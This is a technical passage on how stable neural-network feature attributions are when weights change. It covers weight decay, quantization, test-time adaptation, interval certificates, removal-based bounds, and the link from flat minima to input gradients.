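Weight decay complicates the simple version of the flatness hypothesis. Noise of a fixed size barely changes the loss along a flat direction, but the weights can drift further in that direction when the data change. Weight decay limits this drift by making the minimum sharper in every direction. In the $w \cdot x + b$ example, it replaces the line of minima with a single minimum at $w = b = 1/(2 + 2\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the attribution is 0.495 wherever training starts. The attribution is now stable, but the penalty, rather than the data, determines the slope.

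### The bound for one hidden layer

The constant $\mathcal{L}$ is hard to analyse in general, so Meyer and colleagues worked it out for a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = \sum_k u_k \, s(w_k \cdot x)$. They assume that the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and that the activation function $s$ has a slope of at most 1 and a second derivative of at most $\beta$. Their result is

$$\mathcal{L} \le \mathbb{E}\,\|\theta\| + \beta \, \mathbb{E}\,\phi(\theta), \qquad \phi(\theta) = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{k,i} u_k^2 w_{ki}^2}$$

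where $\phi$ is the path norm, which measures the combined strength of all routes from an input feature to the output.

ReLU is not smooth enough to qualify because its slope jumps at zero. Softplus, $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$, is a rounded version of ReLU that does qualify. A small $\beta$ gives a gentle bend, and as $\beta$ grows the function approaches ReLU.

A single unit, $f(x) = s(w \cdot x)$, shows where the two terms come from. Its gradient is $s'(w \cdot x)\,w$, and its mixed derivative is

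$$M = s'(w \cdot x)\, I + s''(w \cdot x)\, w x^\top$$

The first part is the direct effect of changing $w$, and the second is the effect of the activation function's curvature. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) analyses the same model when the input changes, and finds that the stability of the gradient depends on the activation's curvature and the size of the weights. In that case the matrix is $s''(w \cdot x)\, w w^\top$, which has no direct part. A linear model's attribution therefore stays the same when the input changes, but still changes whenever the weights do.

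The published proof omits a factor that depends on $d$, here the number of input features. Summing every entry of $M$ can multiply the bound by as much as $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 4 for a table with 18 features and about 390 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. The correction matters little when comparing networks with the same inputs, and Meyer and colleagues intend the bounds for such qualitative comparisons rather than for numerical estimates.

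### Weight decay and softplus in practice

Meyer and colleagues tested these predictions on networks with five layers of 50 units, which are deeper than the theory covers. They used three tabular datasets: the World Health Organization (WHO) life-expectancy data, with 2,928 rows and 18 features; HELOC, with 9,871 loan applications and 23 features; and Adult, with 32,561 people and six features. The original WHO data stopped before 2012, and the update added the later years. For the other two datasets, they added Gaussian noise to the training inputs.

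The table gives the average WHO results. "Agreement" is the share of an input's top features that stayed among the top features with the same sign after retraining.

| Network | Weight change, fine-tuned | Gradient change, fine-tuned | Weight change, retrained | Gradient change, retrained | Agreement, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 1.69 | 0.201 | 3.97 | 0.295 | 0.63 |
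| ReLU, decay 0.001 | 1.53 | 0.122 | 3.50 | 0.150 | 0.64 |
| ReLU, decay 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.010 | 1.79 | 0.003 | 0.73 |
| Softplus $\beta = 10$, decay 0.001 | 1.37 | 0.096 | 2.60 | 0.102 | 0.72 |
| Softplus $\beta = 5$, decay 0.001 | 1.23 | 0.070 | 1.97 | 0.076 | 0.77 |

All the changes go in the predicted direction, and test accuracy stayed between about 91% and 94%, but the size of the benefit depends a lot on the measure. Under retraining, the strongest weight decay cut the gradient change about a hundredfold, from 0.295 to 0.003, while agreement rose only from 0.63 to 0.73. This is probably because strong weight decay shrinks the gradients themselves, and therefore the distance between any two of them. Softplus with $\beta = 5$ only halved the gradient change compared with ReLU at the same weight decay, but it gave the highest agreement, so it was the better intervention for someone who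 reads a ranked list of reasons.

Results on the other datasets were similar but less uniform. On HELOC, stronger weight decay and lower curvature both made the gradients more stable, and the agreement of plain gradients fell sharply once the noise in the data exceeded 0.1. On Adult, softplus had little effect under fine-tuning, which Meyer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training to an exact minimum.

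The attribution method mattered more than either intervention. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, kept 94% of the top five features on HELOC, compared with 55% for plain gradients. On WHO, SmoothGrad's agreement was already 0.94 without weight decay and never rose above 0.95.

Meyer and colleagues also varied the training settings on HELOC. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and longer training of the original network all made gradients less stable under retraining. They suggest that each change gives the two training runs more opportunity to diverge. Researchers often associate high learning rates and small batches with flatter minima, so these results seem to conflict with the hypothesis that flatter minima give more stable attributions, although nobody measured the flatness of these networks.

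### Quantization and adaptation after deployment

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, rounded the weights of five image classifiers to 8 and 4 bits and compared the attribution maps with those at full precision. The two tasks were telling pizza from steak and telling motorbikes from bicycles. The maps came from Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by the gradient of the class score, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the picture. The table gives the average correlation with the full-precision map.

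| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Accuracy fell only slightly, so it was a poor indicator of these differences. LIME's alterations are random, and some of its low scores may be due to that randomness rather than the rounding, though the DenseNet161 results show that the effect of randomness can be small.

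On images that a network misclassified only after rounding, the average correlation between the Grad-CAM maps from before and after rounding was negative. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that the rounded networks relied on different parts of the image. The changed prediction may be a simpler explanation for part of this result. With only two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so if each map explains its own network's prediction, the map will tend to reverse when the prediction changes.

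Test-time adaptation updates a deployed network on new, unlabelled data. In *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on attributions, mainly using Integrated Gradients. Their 2,958 runs covered five networks that classify tissue samples and 17 adaptation methods, including a baseline with no adaptation. They scored stability as the average of six similarity measures, where 1 means an unchanged map.

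With Tent, which trains the network's normalization layers to make its predictions more confident, the stability of the maps fell from 0.890 after one step per batch to 0.864 after eight. The network mattered more than the number of steps, with stability at 0.895 on ResNet-50 but 0.482 on EfficientNet-B3. EfficientNets were the most fragile networks under both quantization and adaptation. Averaged over all networks, Tent changed the AUC (a measure of how well a classifier separates the classes) by only 0.001. The three Transformers scored at least 0.997 for stability on average, but Bahumanya and colleagues adapted only these networks' last normalization layers and final classifier, so the comparison does not show that Transformers are inherently more stable.

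One of the 17 methods, SAR, uses SAM while adapting and scored 0.834 on EfficientNet-B3, far above Tent. But SAR also filters out unreliable samples, and EATA, which filters samples without SAM, scored 0.792. On ResNet-50, SAR was no steadier than Tent.

The evidence for language models is less direct. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) made ten copies of the small model DistilBERT, added noise with $\sigma = 0.02$ to their attention weights, and ranked the words of ten sentences by the attention they received. The average rank correlation between copies was 0.64, and 88% of neighbouring word pairs changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. Only 14.5% of pairs did so when they instead fine-tuned the model with five seeds. They did not check whether the noisy copies still made sensible predictions. The noise was probably not small, since models of this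 family start training from random weights with a standard deviation of about 0.02.

*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) reports that quantization makes feature attributions less faithful on average, especially in smaller models. Whether the attributions change is a separate question. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) counts influential neurons instead of input features. Llama-2-7B had 1,280 of them at 16 bits and 1,279 at 8 bits, but they were not necessarily the same neurons.

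### Measuring weight stability

These studies use different noise, controls and measures, so their numbers are hard to compare. A test of weight stability could proceed as follows.

1. Fix what the attribution explains. Besides keeping the method and the inputs the same, explain the same class in every copy of the network, even if a copy predicts another one.

2. Match the noise to the change of interest. Additive noise suits errors of a fixed size, and multiplicative noise suits errors that grow with the weight or comparisons between differently scaled networks. For fine-tuning or quantization, use the actual new weights, because those changes are not random in the way that Gaussian noise is.

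3. Try several noise levels. Rounding to values a distance $\Delta$ apart gives errors with a standard deviation of about $\Delta/\sqrt{12}$. For weights between −1 and 1, that is about 0.002 at 8 bits and 0.04 at 4 bits. At low noise, the average squared change in the attribution should grow in proportion to $\sigma^2$. Where it stops doing so, the mixed derivative no longer describes what is happening.

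4. Take enough draws. In the worst case, where all the variation lies in one direction, $N$ draws give the average squared change with a relative standard error of about $\sqrt{2/N}$. This is 14% for 100 draws and 5% for 800. For small noise there is a shortcut that avoids storing $M$. Multiply the entries of the input gradient by random signs, add them up, differentiate the sum with respect to the weights, and square the length of the result. Its average over random signs is the squared norm of $M$.

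5. Check the predictions of every copy. Record the accuracy, the share of inputs that keep their label, and the change in the class score. Report the attribution change both for all inputs and for those that keep their label. If accuracy has collapsed, the test describes a broken network. The reverse can also happen: in the study by Bahumanya and colleagues, a method called T3A left every map unchanged but lowered the AUC by 0.134, because it altered only the final classification rule.

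6. Measure the attribution method's own randomness by repeating it on unchanged weights. Caraker and colleagues did this for KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that relies on sampling, using data on breast tumours. With one fixed network, 11% of feature pairs had an unstable order, and quadrupling the number of background samples reduced this to 4%. Across 20 separately trained networks, the figure was 87%. Plain gradients should give the same answer each time.

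7. Report the size of the change as well as its effect on the ranking. For size, Chiaburu and colleagues divide the total variance of the attribution by its original squared length and by the number of features, which stops a network from looking stable merely because its gradients are small. Add a rank correlation or top-k overlap, and give the spread over inputs as well as the mean. Random draws estimate typical behaviour, and only a proof can limit the worst case.

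## Proven limits on how far an attribution can move

Adding random noise to the weights shows how far an attribution typically moves, but the largest possible move can be much greater. Suppose one feature's score depends on a million weights, and its row of the mixed derivative has length $m$. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every weight typically moves the score by about $\sigma m$. The noise vector has length about $1{,}000\sigma$, and a step of that length along the row would move the score by about $1{,}000\sigma m$. Random draws almost never point in this direction, but real changes to a network need not be random. Someone can also alter a model's weights so that its explanations change while its predictions stay the same. Ruling out such cases requires a proof that covers every weight setting within some range.

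### Intervals around every weight

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, developed a way to calculate such limits for gradient attributions. They replace each weight $W$ with the interval from $W - \gamma|W|$ to $W + \gamma|W|$, so $\gamma = 0.025$ lets every weight change by up to 2.5%. As with multiplicative noise, rescaling the layers does not change the result. The calculation has three steps.

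1. In the forward pass, multiply the intervals of the incoming values by the intervals of the weights and add up the results, layer by layer. ReLU and similar activation functions never decrease, so applying them to both ends of an interval gives the interval of the unit's output.

2. Find the possible slopes of each unit. A ReLU unit has slope 1 if its input interval is entirely positive and 0 if it is entirely negative. If the interval contains zero, allow any slope from 0 to 1.

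3. In the backward pass, multiply the slopes by the weight intervals from the output back to the input, as in an ordinary gradient calculation. This gives a lower and an upper limit for each entry of the input gradient.

Every network whose weights lie within the intervals has an input gradient between these limits. Calculating the limits takes about as much computation as four forward passes. The limits can be wider than the true range, so an attribution with wide limits may still be stable.

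Here is the calculation for a network with one input and two hidden units:

$$f(x) = v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x) + v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x + b)$$

Let $v_1 = 1$, $w_1 = 2$, $v_2 = -1$, $w_2 = 1$ and $b = -0.95$. At $x = 1$ both units are active, so the gradient is $2 - 1 = 1$. Now let each of the five numbers vary by 10%.

In the forward pass, the first unit's input is between 1.8 and 2.2, so its slope is always 1. The second unit's input is at least $0.9 - 1.045 = -0.145$ and at most $1.1 - 0.855 = 0.245$. This interval contains zero, so the second unit's slope can be anything from 0 to 1.

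In the backward pass, the first unit contributes between $0.9 \times 1.8 = 1.62$ and $1.1 \times 2.2 = 2.42$ to the gradient. The second contributes between $-1.1 \times 1.1 = -1.21$ and 0. The gradient therefore lies between 0.41 and 2.42, so it can more than double but can't change sign.

Both limits can be reached in this example. The mixed derivative alone would put the gradient between 0.4 and 1.6, because it does not account for the case where the second unit switches off.

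For matrix products, Wicker and colleagues use a slightly looser rule that is easier to differentiate. If one number lies within $r_a$ of $a$ and another within $r_b$ of $b$, their product lies within $|a| r_b + r_a |b| + r_a r_b$ of $ab$. For $v_1 w_1$, this gives a range of 1.58 to 2.42 instead of 1.62 to 2.42.

### The training penalty and its cost

The limits are differentiable functions of the weights, so training can also make them narrower. If $\delta_i$ is the width of the interval for feature $i$, the new objective is

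$$L + \alpha \sum_i \delta_i$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a two-dimensional example, increasing the width of the intervals used in training eventually produced a linear classifier. A network can also reduce the penalty by shrinking all its gradients, so narrow limits don't guarantee a stable ranking of features.

Wicker and colleagues tested the method on six datasets. The last three come from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images.

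| Dataset | Task | Changes tested | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Inputs | None found |
| German Credit | Good or bad credit rating | Inputs | None found |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | Inputs | About 2% per 0.01 of input interval used in training |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Pneumonia in chest X-rays | Inputs and weights | 3% |
| DermaMNIST | Skin conditions | Inputs and weights | 5% |
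| BloodMNIST | Blood disorders | Inputs and weights | 20% |

The medical-image experiments used small convolutional networks, trained with intervals of 1% around the weights and tested with intervals of 2.5%. Only networks trained with the penalty obtained useful certificates. On PneumoniaMNIST, the ordinary network withstood most of the attacks tried but still could not be certified.

Each of these certificates guarantees that no network within the intervals produces a map close to a particular target map, but the map could still change in other ways. The test used 20 target maps, each with a small bright square near a corner of the image.

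A range of 2.5% is also narrow compared with common updates. If weights lie between −1 and 1, rounding them to 8 bits can move a weight by up to 0.004, which is more than 2.5% of any weight smaller than 0.16 in magnitude.

### Why the limits loosen with depth

Wicker and colleagues didn't test the effect of depth, but they report that the approximations become too loose for networks as large as VGG16, which has 16 layers of weights. This happens mainly because intervals discard the relationships between values. Suppose two hidden units both equal $x$ and the output is their difference. The output is always zero, but if $x$ can be anything from −1 to 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2.

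*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) analyses this effect for intervals around the inputs. In a two-layer linear network with random weights and 500 hidden units, the true output range is on average only 0.056 times as wide as the calculated one, so the calculated range is about 18 times too wide. The ratio falls exponentially with depth, and with six layers of this width the calculated range is over 5,000 times too wide. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that the calculated range can grow exponentially with depth even when the true range doesn't grow at all.

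Training with intervals counteracts this but lowers accuracy. Mao and colleagues compared four-layer networks on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel to change by up to 2/255 of its range. Adversarial training, which uses worst-case inputs but no intervals, gave a ratio of 0.001 and an accuracy of 81.2%. Interval training raised the ratio to 0.803 but reduced accuracy to 63.0%. Among interval-trained networks with 3 to 13 layers, certified accuracy on the training set was highest at 7 layers.

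These results concern the output rather than the gradient. Depth probably loosens a gradient certificate at least as much, since the gradient also needs a backward pass and every layer adds new intervals for its own weights. Some later certificates avoid intervals. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), for example, uses random noise instead, but it covers changes to the input rather than the weights.

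### Attributions that remove features

Removal-based attributions, such as occlusion and Shapley values, need only the model's outputs, so it is easier to prove limits on how far they can move. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) describes each method by how it removes features and how it combines the resulting outputs into scores.

A method can remove a feature by replacing it with a fixed baseline value, by averaging the output over values drawn from the whole dataset (marginal removal), or by averaging it over values that are plausible given the remaining features (conditional removal). Occlusion compares the output with and without the feature. The Shapley and Banzhaf values average this difference over sets of other features but weight the sets differently, and RISE averages the output over all sets that include the feature.

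For two models $f$ and $f'$ and the same input $x$, their theorem is

$$\|\phi(f, x) - \phi(f', x)\|_2 \le h \, \|f - f'\|$$

The constant $h$ is $2\sqrt{d}$ for occlusion, Shapley and Banzhaf values, and $\sqrt{d}$ for RISE, where $d$ is the number of features. The distance $\|f - f'\|$ is the largest difference between the two models' outputs, taken over all inputs for baseline and marginal removal, but only over inputs that can occur in the data for conditional removal.

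To prove the bound, suppose no output changes by more than $\eta$. The average output after removing some features then also changes by at most $\eta$. An occlusion, Shapley or Banzhaf score is a difference between two such outputs, or an average of such differences, so it changes by at most $2\eta$. A vector of $d$ such scores therefore moves a Euclidean distance of at most $\sqrt{d \times 4\eta^2} = 2\sqrt{d}\,\eta$.

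With 20 features and a largest output change of 0.01, each score moves by at most 0.02 and the whole attribution by at most 0.089. Two features whose scores differ by more than 0.04 stay in the same order. For the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, the limit on the whole attribution is 4.5, which is too loose to be useful when the output is a probability. If the method removes patches of 16 by 16 pixels, there are 196 features and the limit is 0.28.

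Lin and colleagues suggest that attributions should therefore survive accurate quantization. However, the theorem requires small output changes on every altered picture that the method uses, and accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't establish that. Some of the LIME maps that Rabbi and colleagues compared changed a lot after rounding to 8 bits, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the theorem.

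### Tests with altered models

An experiment by Lin and colleagues shows why it matters how features are removed. They generated data in which the first two of four features were always equal, and built two logistic regression models with coefficients $(5, 0, 3, 1)$ and $(0, 5, 3, 1)$. The models give identical outputs only when the first two features are equal, as they always are in this data. With conditional removal, the Shapley values of the two models were almost identical. With baseline or marginal removal they could differ a lot, because these methods create inputs in which the first two features differ. The advantage of conditional removal shrank when the two features were less strongly correlated.

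Conditional removal achieves this stability by giving the first two features equal credit, even though each model uses only one of them. The gradients of the models' logits are the coefficients, so they do show which feature each model uses.

Lin and colleagues also replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input. On a wine-quality dataset with 11 features, the correlation between the original and new removal-based attributions fell to almost zero once the whole network was random. For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, it stayed around 0.5, probably because both methods multiply by input values, which hadn't changed. Results on three image datasets were similar. The theorem doesn't predict this contrast because it only sets an upper limit on how much an attribution can change.

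Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, compared output-based and derivative-based explanations of whole models. Partial dependence, the average output when a feature is set to a given value, can change by at most the largest change in the outputs. Accumulated local effects add up the average derivative as the feature rises from its minimum. They can change by at most the largest change in the derivative multiplied by the feature's distance from that minimum.

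Baniecki and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to successive layers of three-layer networks on six tabular datasets, repeating each test 20 times. In these experiments, however, the derivative-based method, accumulated local effects, often changed significantly less than partial dependence. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because upper limits on how far each method can move don't determine which will move more in practice. The noise was also drastic, and they count the weak response of accumulated local effects to it as a fault.

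Shapley values can also be unstable in models other than neural networks. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes reporting a range for each Shapley value in decision trees and random forests, where small changes to the training data can alter the trees considerably.

### What a flat loss can limit

A removal-based attribution can change only if the model's output changes on at least one of the inputs that the method queries, whereas a gradient can change even when those outputs stay the same. Suppose an update changes $f(x) = x$ to $x - 0.01\sin(100\pi x)$. No output changes by more than 0.01, and the outputs at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ don't change at all. Occlusion at $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0 queries only those two inputs, so its score is still 1, but the gradient at $x = 1$ falls from 1 to −2.14.

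Integrated Gradients falls between the two families. With a single feature, its score equals the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, so it also stays at 1 in this example. With several features, the outputs determine only the sum of the scores, and how that sum is divided among the features can still change.

Removal-based attributions are not always more stable than the input gradient. A change in the output at a distant baseline can alter an occlusion score without affecting the gradient at the input.

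A flat loss is more directly useful for removal-based attributions because it limits changes in the output, though only at the training inputs. For the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(f - y)^2$ and a perfect fit, the rise in average loss is half the average squared change in the output. If noise raises the loss by 0.005, the root-mean-square change in the outputs is 0.1. The theorem, however, depends on the largest change over all the queried inputs, some of which may look nothing like the training data. In the $w \cdot x + b$ example, moving the weights along the flat direction leaves the output unchanged at the training input $x = 1$ but changes it at $x = 0$, so the occlusion attribution with a baseline of 0 reverses sign, as the gradient does. Flatness should help most with conditional removal, which queries realistic inputs, and least with baselines such as black patches.

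The link between flatness and stable attributions also depends on which output is attributed. With cross-entropy and two classes, the correct class's raw score can go from 10 above the other class's to 20 above it while the loss falls by less than 0.0001. A flat loss is therefore weak evidence that attributions of the raw score are stable, but stronger evidence for attributions of the probability, which also barely changes.

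A flat loss alone does not limit how far a gradient attribution can move when the weights are perturbed. A limit requires a further assumption, such as a restriction on how sharply the function can bend between training inputs.

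## From flat minima to smaller input gradients

Almost every neural network first multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Flatness describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights, but Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, used this multiplication to prove that a flat minimum also limits the size of the network's input gradients at the training points. This result limits only the gradient's length, and an attribution map also depends on its direction.

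### The first-layer argument

Write the network as $f(x) = F(W_1 x)$, where $W_1$ is the weight matrix of the first layer and $F$ is everything after it. Let $q$ be the list of derivatives of the output with respect to the entries of $W_1 x$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{W_1} f = q\,x^\top, \qquad \nabla_x f = W_1^\top q$$

Both gradients contain $q$. The first has length $\|q\|\,\|x\|$. The second has length at most $\|W_1\|\,\|q\|$, where $\|W_1\|$ is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Eliminating $\|q\|$ gives

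$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|} \, \|\nabla_{W_1} f\|$$

If small changes to the first layer's weights barely change the output, small changes to the input barely change it either, unless those weights are large or the input is small.

For squared loss and a perfect fit, the trace of the weight Hessian is the average squared length of $\nabla_\theta f$ over the training inputs. The first layer's weights are only some of the weights in $\theta$, so $\|\nabla_{W_1} f\|$ is at most $\|\nabla_\theta f\|$. Squaring the inequality and averaging it over the $n$ training inputs gives

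$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2 \le \frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i \|x_i\|^2} \, \mathrm{tr}(H)$$

The two-weight network $f(x) = v \cdot w \cdot x$ shows where this bound is tight and where it is loose. Its first layer is $w$, and at $x = 1$ both sides of the first inequality equal $|vw|$. The bound with the full trace is $w^2(v^2 + w^2)$, which is 2 at $v = w = 1$, about 1 at $v = 10$, $w = 0.1$, and 10,001 at $v = 0.1$, $w = 10$. All three networks compute $f(x) = x$, and the last two have the same trace.

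Rescaling is a problem only in the step from the first layer's gradient to the full trace. It multiplies $\|W_1\|$ and $\|\nabla_{W_1} f\|$ by reciprocal factors, so their product does not change, but the full trace also includes the other layers' gradients, whose changes do not cancel in this way.

Ma and Ying argue that ordinary training keeps the layers balanced and so avoids the worst cases. They tracked $\|W_1\|$ in a network trained on Fashion-MNIST. It rose from 1.03 at the start to 2.01 after 10,000 steps and 2.27 after 50,000, by which point it had almost stopped growing. The bound contains $\|W_1\|^2$, which grew almost fivefold, so the trace would have had to fall by the same factor to keep the bound constant.

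### Inputs near the training data

The bound above covers only the training inputs. Ma and Ying extended it to nearby inputs by turning a change in the input into a change in the weights. Moving from a training input $x_*$ to a nearby input $x$ has the same effect on the first layer's output as keeping $x_*$ and adding

$$V = \frac{W_1 (x - x_*)\, x_*^\top}{\|x_*\|^2}$$

to the weights. The length of $V$ is at most $\|W_1\|\,\|x - x_*\| / \|x_*\|$.

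They then assume that the weight gradient at $x_*$ does not grow too much when the weights move by up to $\delta$: its length stays below $C(\|\nabla_\theta f(x_*)\| + 1)$ for some constant $C$. It follows that every input within $\delta\|x_*\|/\|W_1\|$ of the training input satisfies

$$\|\nabla_x f(x)\| \le \frac{C\,\|W_1\|}{\|x_*\|} \big(\|\nabla_\theta f(x_*)\| + 1\big)$$

This assumption restricts how the function changes around the minimum, and a small trace at the minimum does not guarantee it. The region the bound covers can also be small. A Fashion-MNIST image has 784 pixels, so scaling each pixel to variance 1 gives the image a norm of about 28. With $\|W_1\| = 2.27$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound covers inputs within about 1.2 of the image, while two images with independent pixels would be about 40 apart.

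### Using every layer

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) note in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* that the argument for the first layer also works for later layers. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why neural networks find simple solutions* that training which keeps weight gradients small also keeps input gradients small.

To combine the layers, let $h_l$ be the input to layer $l$, so that $h_1 = x$, and let $\partial h_l / \partial x$ be the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the network's input. The gradient for $W_l$ again shares a factor with the gradient for $h_l$, and the chain rule carries the latter back to $x$:

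$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W_l\|\,\|\partial h_l/\partial x\|}{\|h_l\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_l} f\|$$

Rearranging, squaring and adding up the layers gives

$$c(x)\,\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2 \le \|\nabla_\theta f(x)\|^2, \qquad c(x) = \sum_l \frac{\|h_l\|^2}{\|W_l\|^2\,\|\partial h_l/\partial x\|^2}$$

The coupling constant $c(x)$ measures how tightly a bound on the weight gradient constrains the input gradient. For squared loss and a perfect fit, the average of $c(x_i)\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2$ over the training inputs is at most the trace of the loss Hessian.

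In the two-weight network, $c = 1/w^2 + 1/v^2$ at $x = 1$. The table compares the two bounds on the squared input gradient, whose true value is 1 in each row.

| $v$ | $w$ | Trace | First-layer bound | $c(x)$ | All-layer bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 | 1.0001 | 100.01 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100.01 | 10,001 | 100.01 | 1 |

The all-layer bound is exact here because $c(x)$ increases with the trace. In deeper networks the bound is generally loose, and it is partly circular because $c(x)$ contains $\partial h_l / \partial x$, the sensitivity of the hidden layers to the input.

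Gamba and colleagues also proved a bound on the input gradient of the loss, rather than of the output. This bound is of little use for attributions of a class score, because at a perfect fit with squared loss, the input gradient of the loss is zero however steep the output is.

The symmetry-quotient flatness described earlier leads to a similar theorem without the redundancy between rescaled copies. Miyagawa proved that, for squared loss and a perfect fit,

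$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2 \le \frac{\Lambda^2 C^2}{\rho^2} \times \text{(quotient flatness)}$$

The bound uses one representative from each family of equivalent networks. $\Lambda$ is the norm of that representative's first layer, and $\rho$ is the length of the shortest training input. The constant $C$ limits how much larger the representative's first-layer gradient can be than the gradient on the quotient space.

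The two-weight network has quotient flatness 1. With $v = w = 1$ as the representative, $\Lambda = C = 1$. With $v = 10$ and $w = 0.1$, $\Lambda = 0.1$ and $C = 10$. The bound is 1 in both cases, so the choice of representative does not affect it here. The theorem assumes that $C$ exists but does not give its value, so for a larger network someone would have to find it. A network that is flat in the quotient sense can therefore still have a weak bound.

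### Measured correlations

Ma and Ying compared the root-mean-square weight gradient with the root-mean-square input gradient in trained networks. They used a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a small VGG-type network on CIFAR-10 and a 14-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, each trained on a subset of the dataset's classes. They trained five networks for each combination of learning rate and batch size. Their scatter plots show a strong correlation in all three cases.

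The theorem does not fully explain this correlation, because $\|W_1\|$ also varies between networks. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) studied the problem in more detail in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*. They use "compression" to mean that a network maps nearby inputs to nearby outputs. One of their measures is maximum local sensitivity, the greatest rate at which the output can change as the input moves, averaged over the inputs. For a network with one output, this is the average length of the input gradient.

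They first improved the bound by replacing the shortest training input with an average over all inputs:

$$\text{sensitivity} \le \|W_1\| \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{\|x_i\|^2}} \, \sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(H)}$$

Averaging $1/\|x_i\|^2$ over the inputs helps when a few of them are nearly blank. If 999 inputs have length 10 and one has length 0.1, the average is 0.11, whereas the factor $1/\min_i\|x_i\|^2$ in Ma and Ying's bound is 100.

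Chen and colleagues then trained 100 networks for each of three combinations: VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, LeNet on CIFAR-10 and a four-layer fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST. The networks in each set differed in learning rate, batch size and starting weights. Sharpness and sensitivity correlated positively in every set. For the fully connected networks, however, sensitivity correlated negatively with the bound that is supposed to limit it, so networks with a lower bound tended to have larger input gradients.

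The inequality still held for each network, but the correlation reversed because the bound multiplies sharpness by the weight norm and the input factor. Chen and colleagues examined the steps of the proof separately and found that the largest gap came from replacing the first layer's gradient with the gradient for all weights. The bound correlated positively with sensitivity until this replacement, which made the correlation negative. The same step makes the bound for the two-weight network depend on scale.

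To fix this, they summed the output's sensitivity to the input of every layer and bounded the total using the weights of every layer. This network-wide sensitivity correlated positively with its bound in all three sets. But this sensitivity differs from an input attribution because most of its terms describe sensitivity to hidden layers.

The relation is clearer within a single training run, where the norms change less. When Chen and colleagues trained VGG-11, sharpness and sensitivity on the training images fell together once the training loss was close to zero. On test images, both rose during training, and sharpness was even higher on the images the network misclassified. A falling trace on the training set is therefore poor evidence that the gradients used to explain new images are shrinking.

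Gamba and colleagues instead varied the width of convolutional networks and ResNets trained on CIFAR images, with up to 20% of the labels randomly changed. As width increased, the average size of the input gradient rose until the networks could just fit the training data, then fell. The Hessian trace rose and fell in the same way. Width also changes the weight norms and how easily a network fits wrong labels, so this result does not show that flatness itself made the gradients smaller.

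The same caution applies to results on regularization, because smaller input gradients can have several causes. Dherin and colleagues measured geometric complexity, the average squared input gradient of the logits (the scores before conversion to probabilities). It fell when they increased a penalty that favours flatter regions, but also when they strengthened weight decay, limited the size of each weight matrix, or added more noise to the labels.

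### Smaller gradients and steadier attributions

Limiting the gradient's length constrains weight stability a little. If two networks' gradients at an input each have length at most $G$, they differ by at most $2G$. But an attribution can reverse completely within this $2G$ bound, and normalizing the maps removes even this guarantee.

The flat direction in the earlier model $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ is an example. The trace is 2 everywhere along it, so the first-layer bound on the squared input gradient is $2w^2$, which is the same for $w = 1$ and $w = -1$. At $w = 10$, $b = -9$, the trace is still 2, but the input gradient is 10. The bound still holds there only because it grows with $w$.

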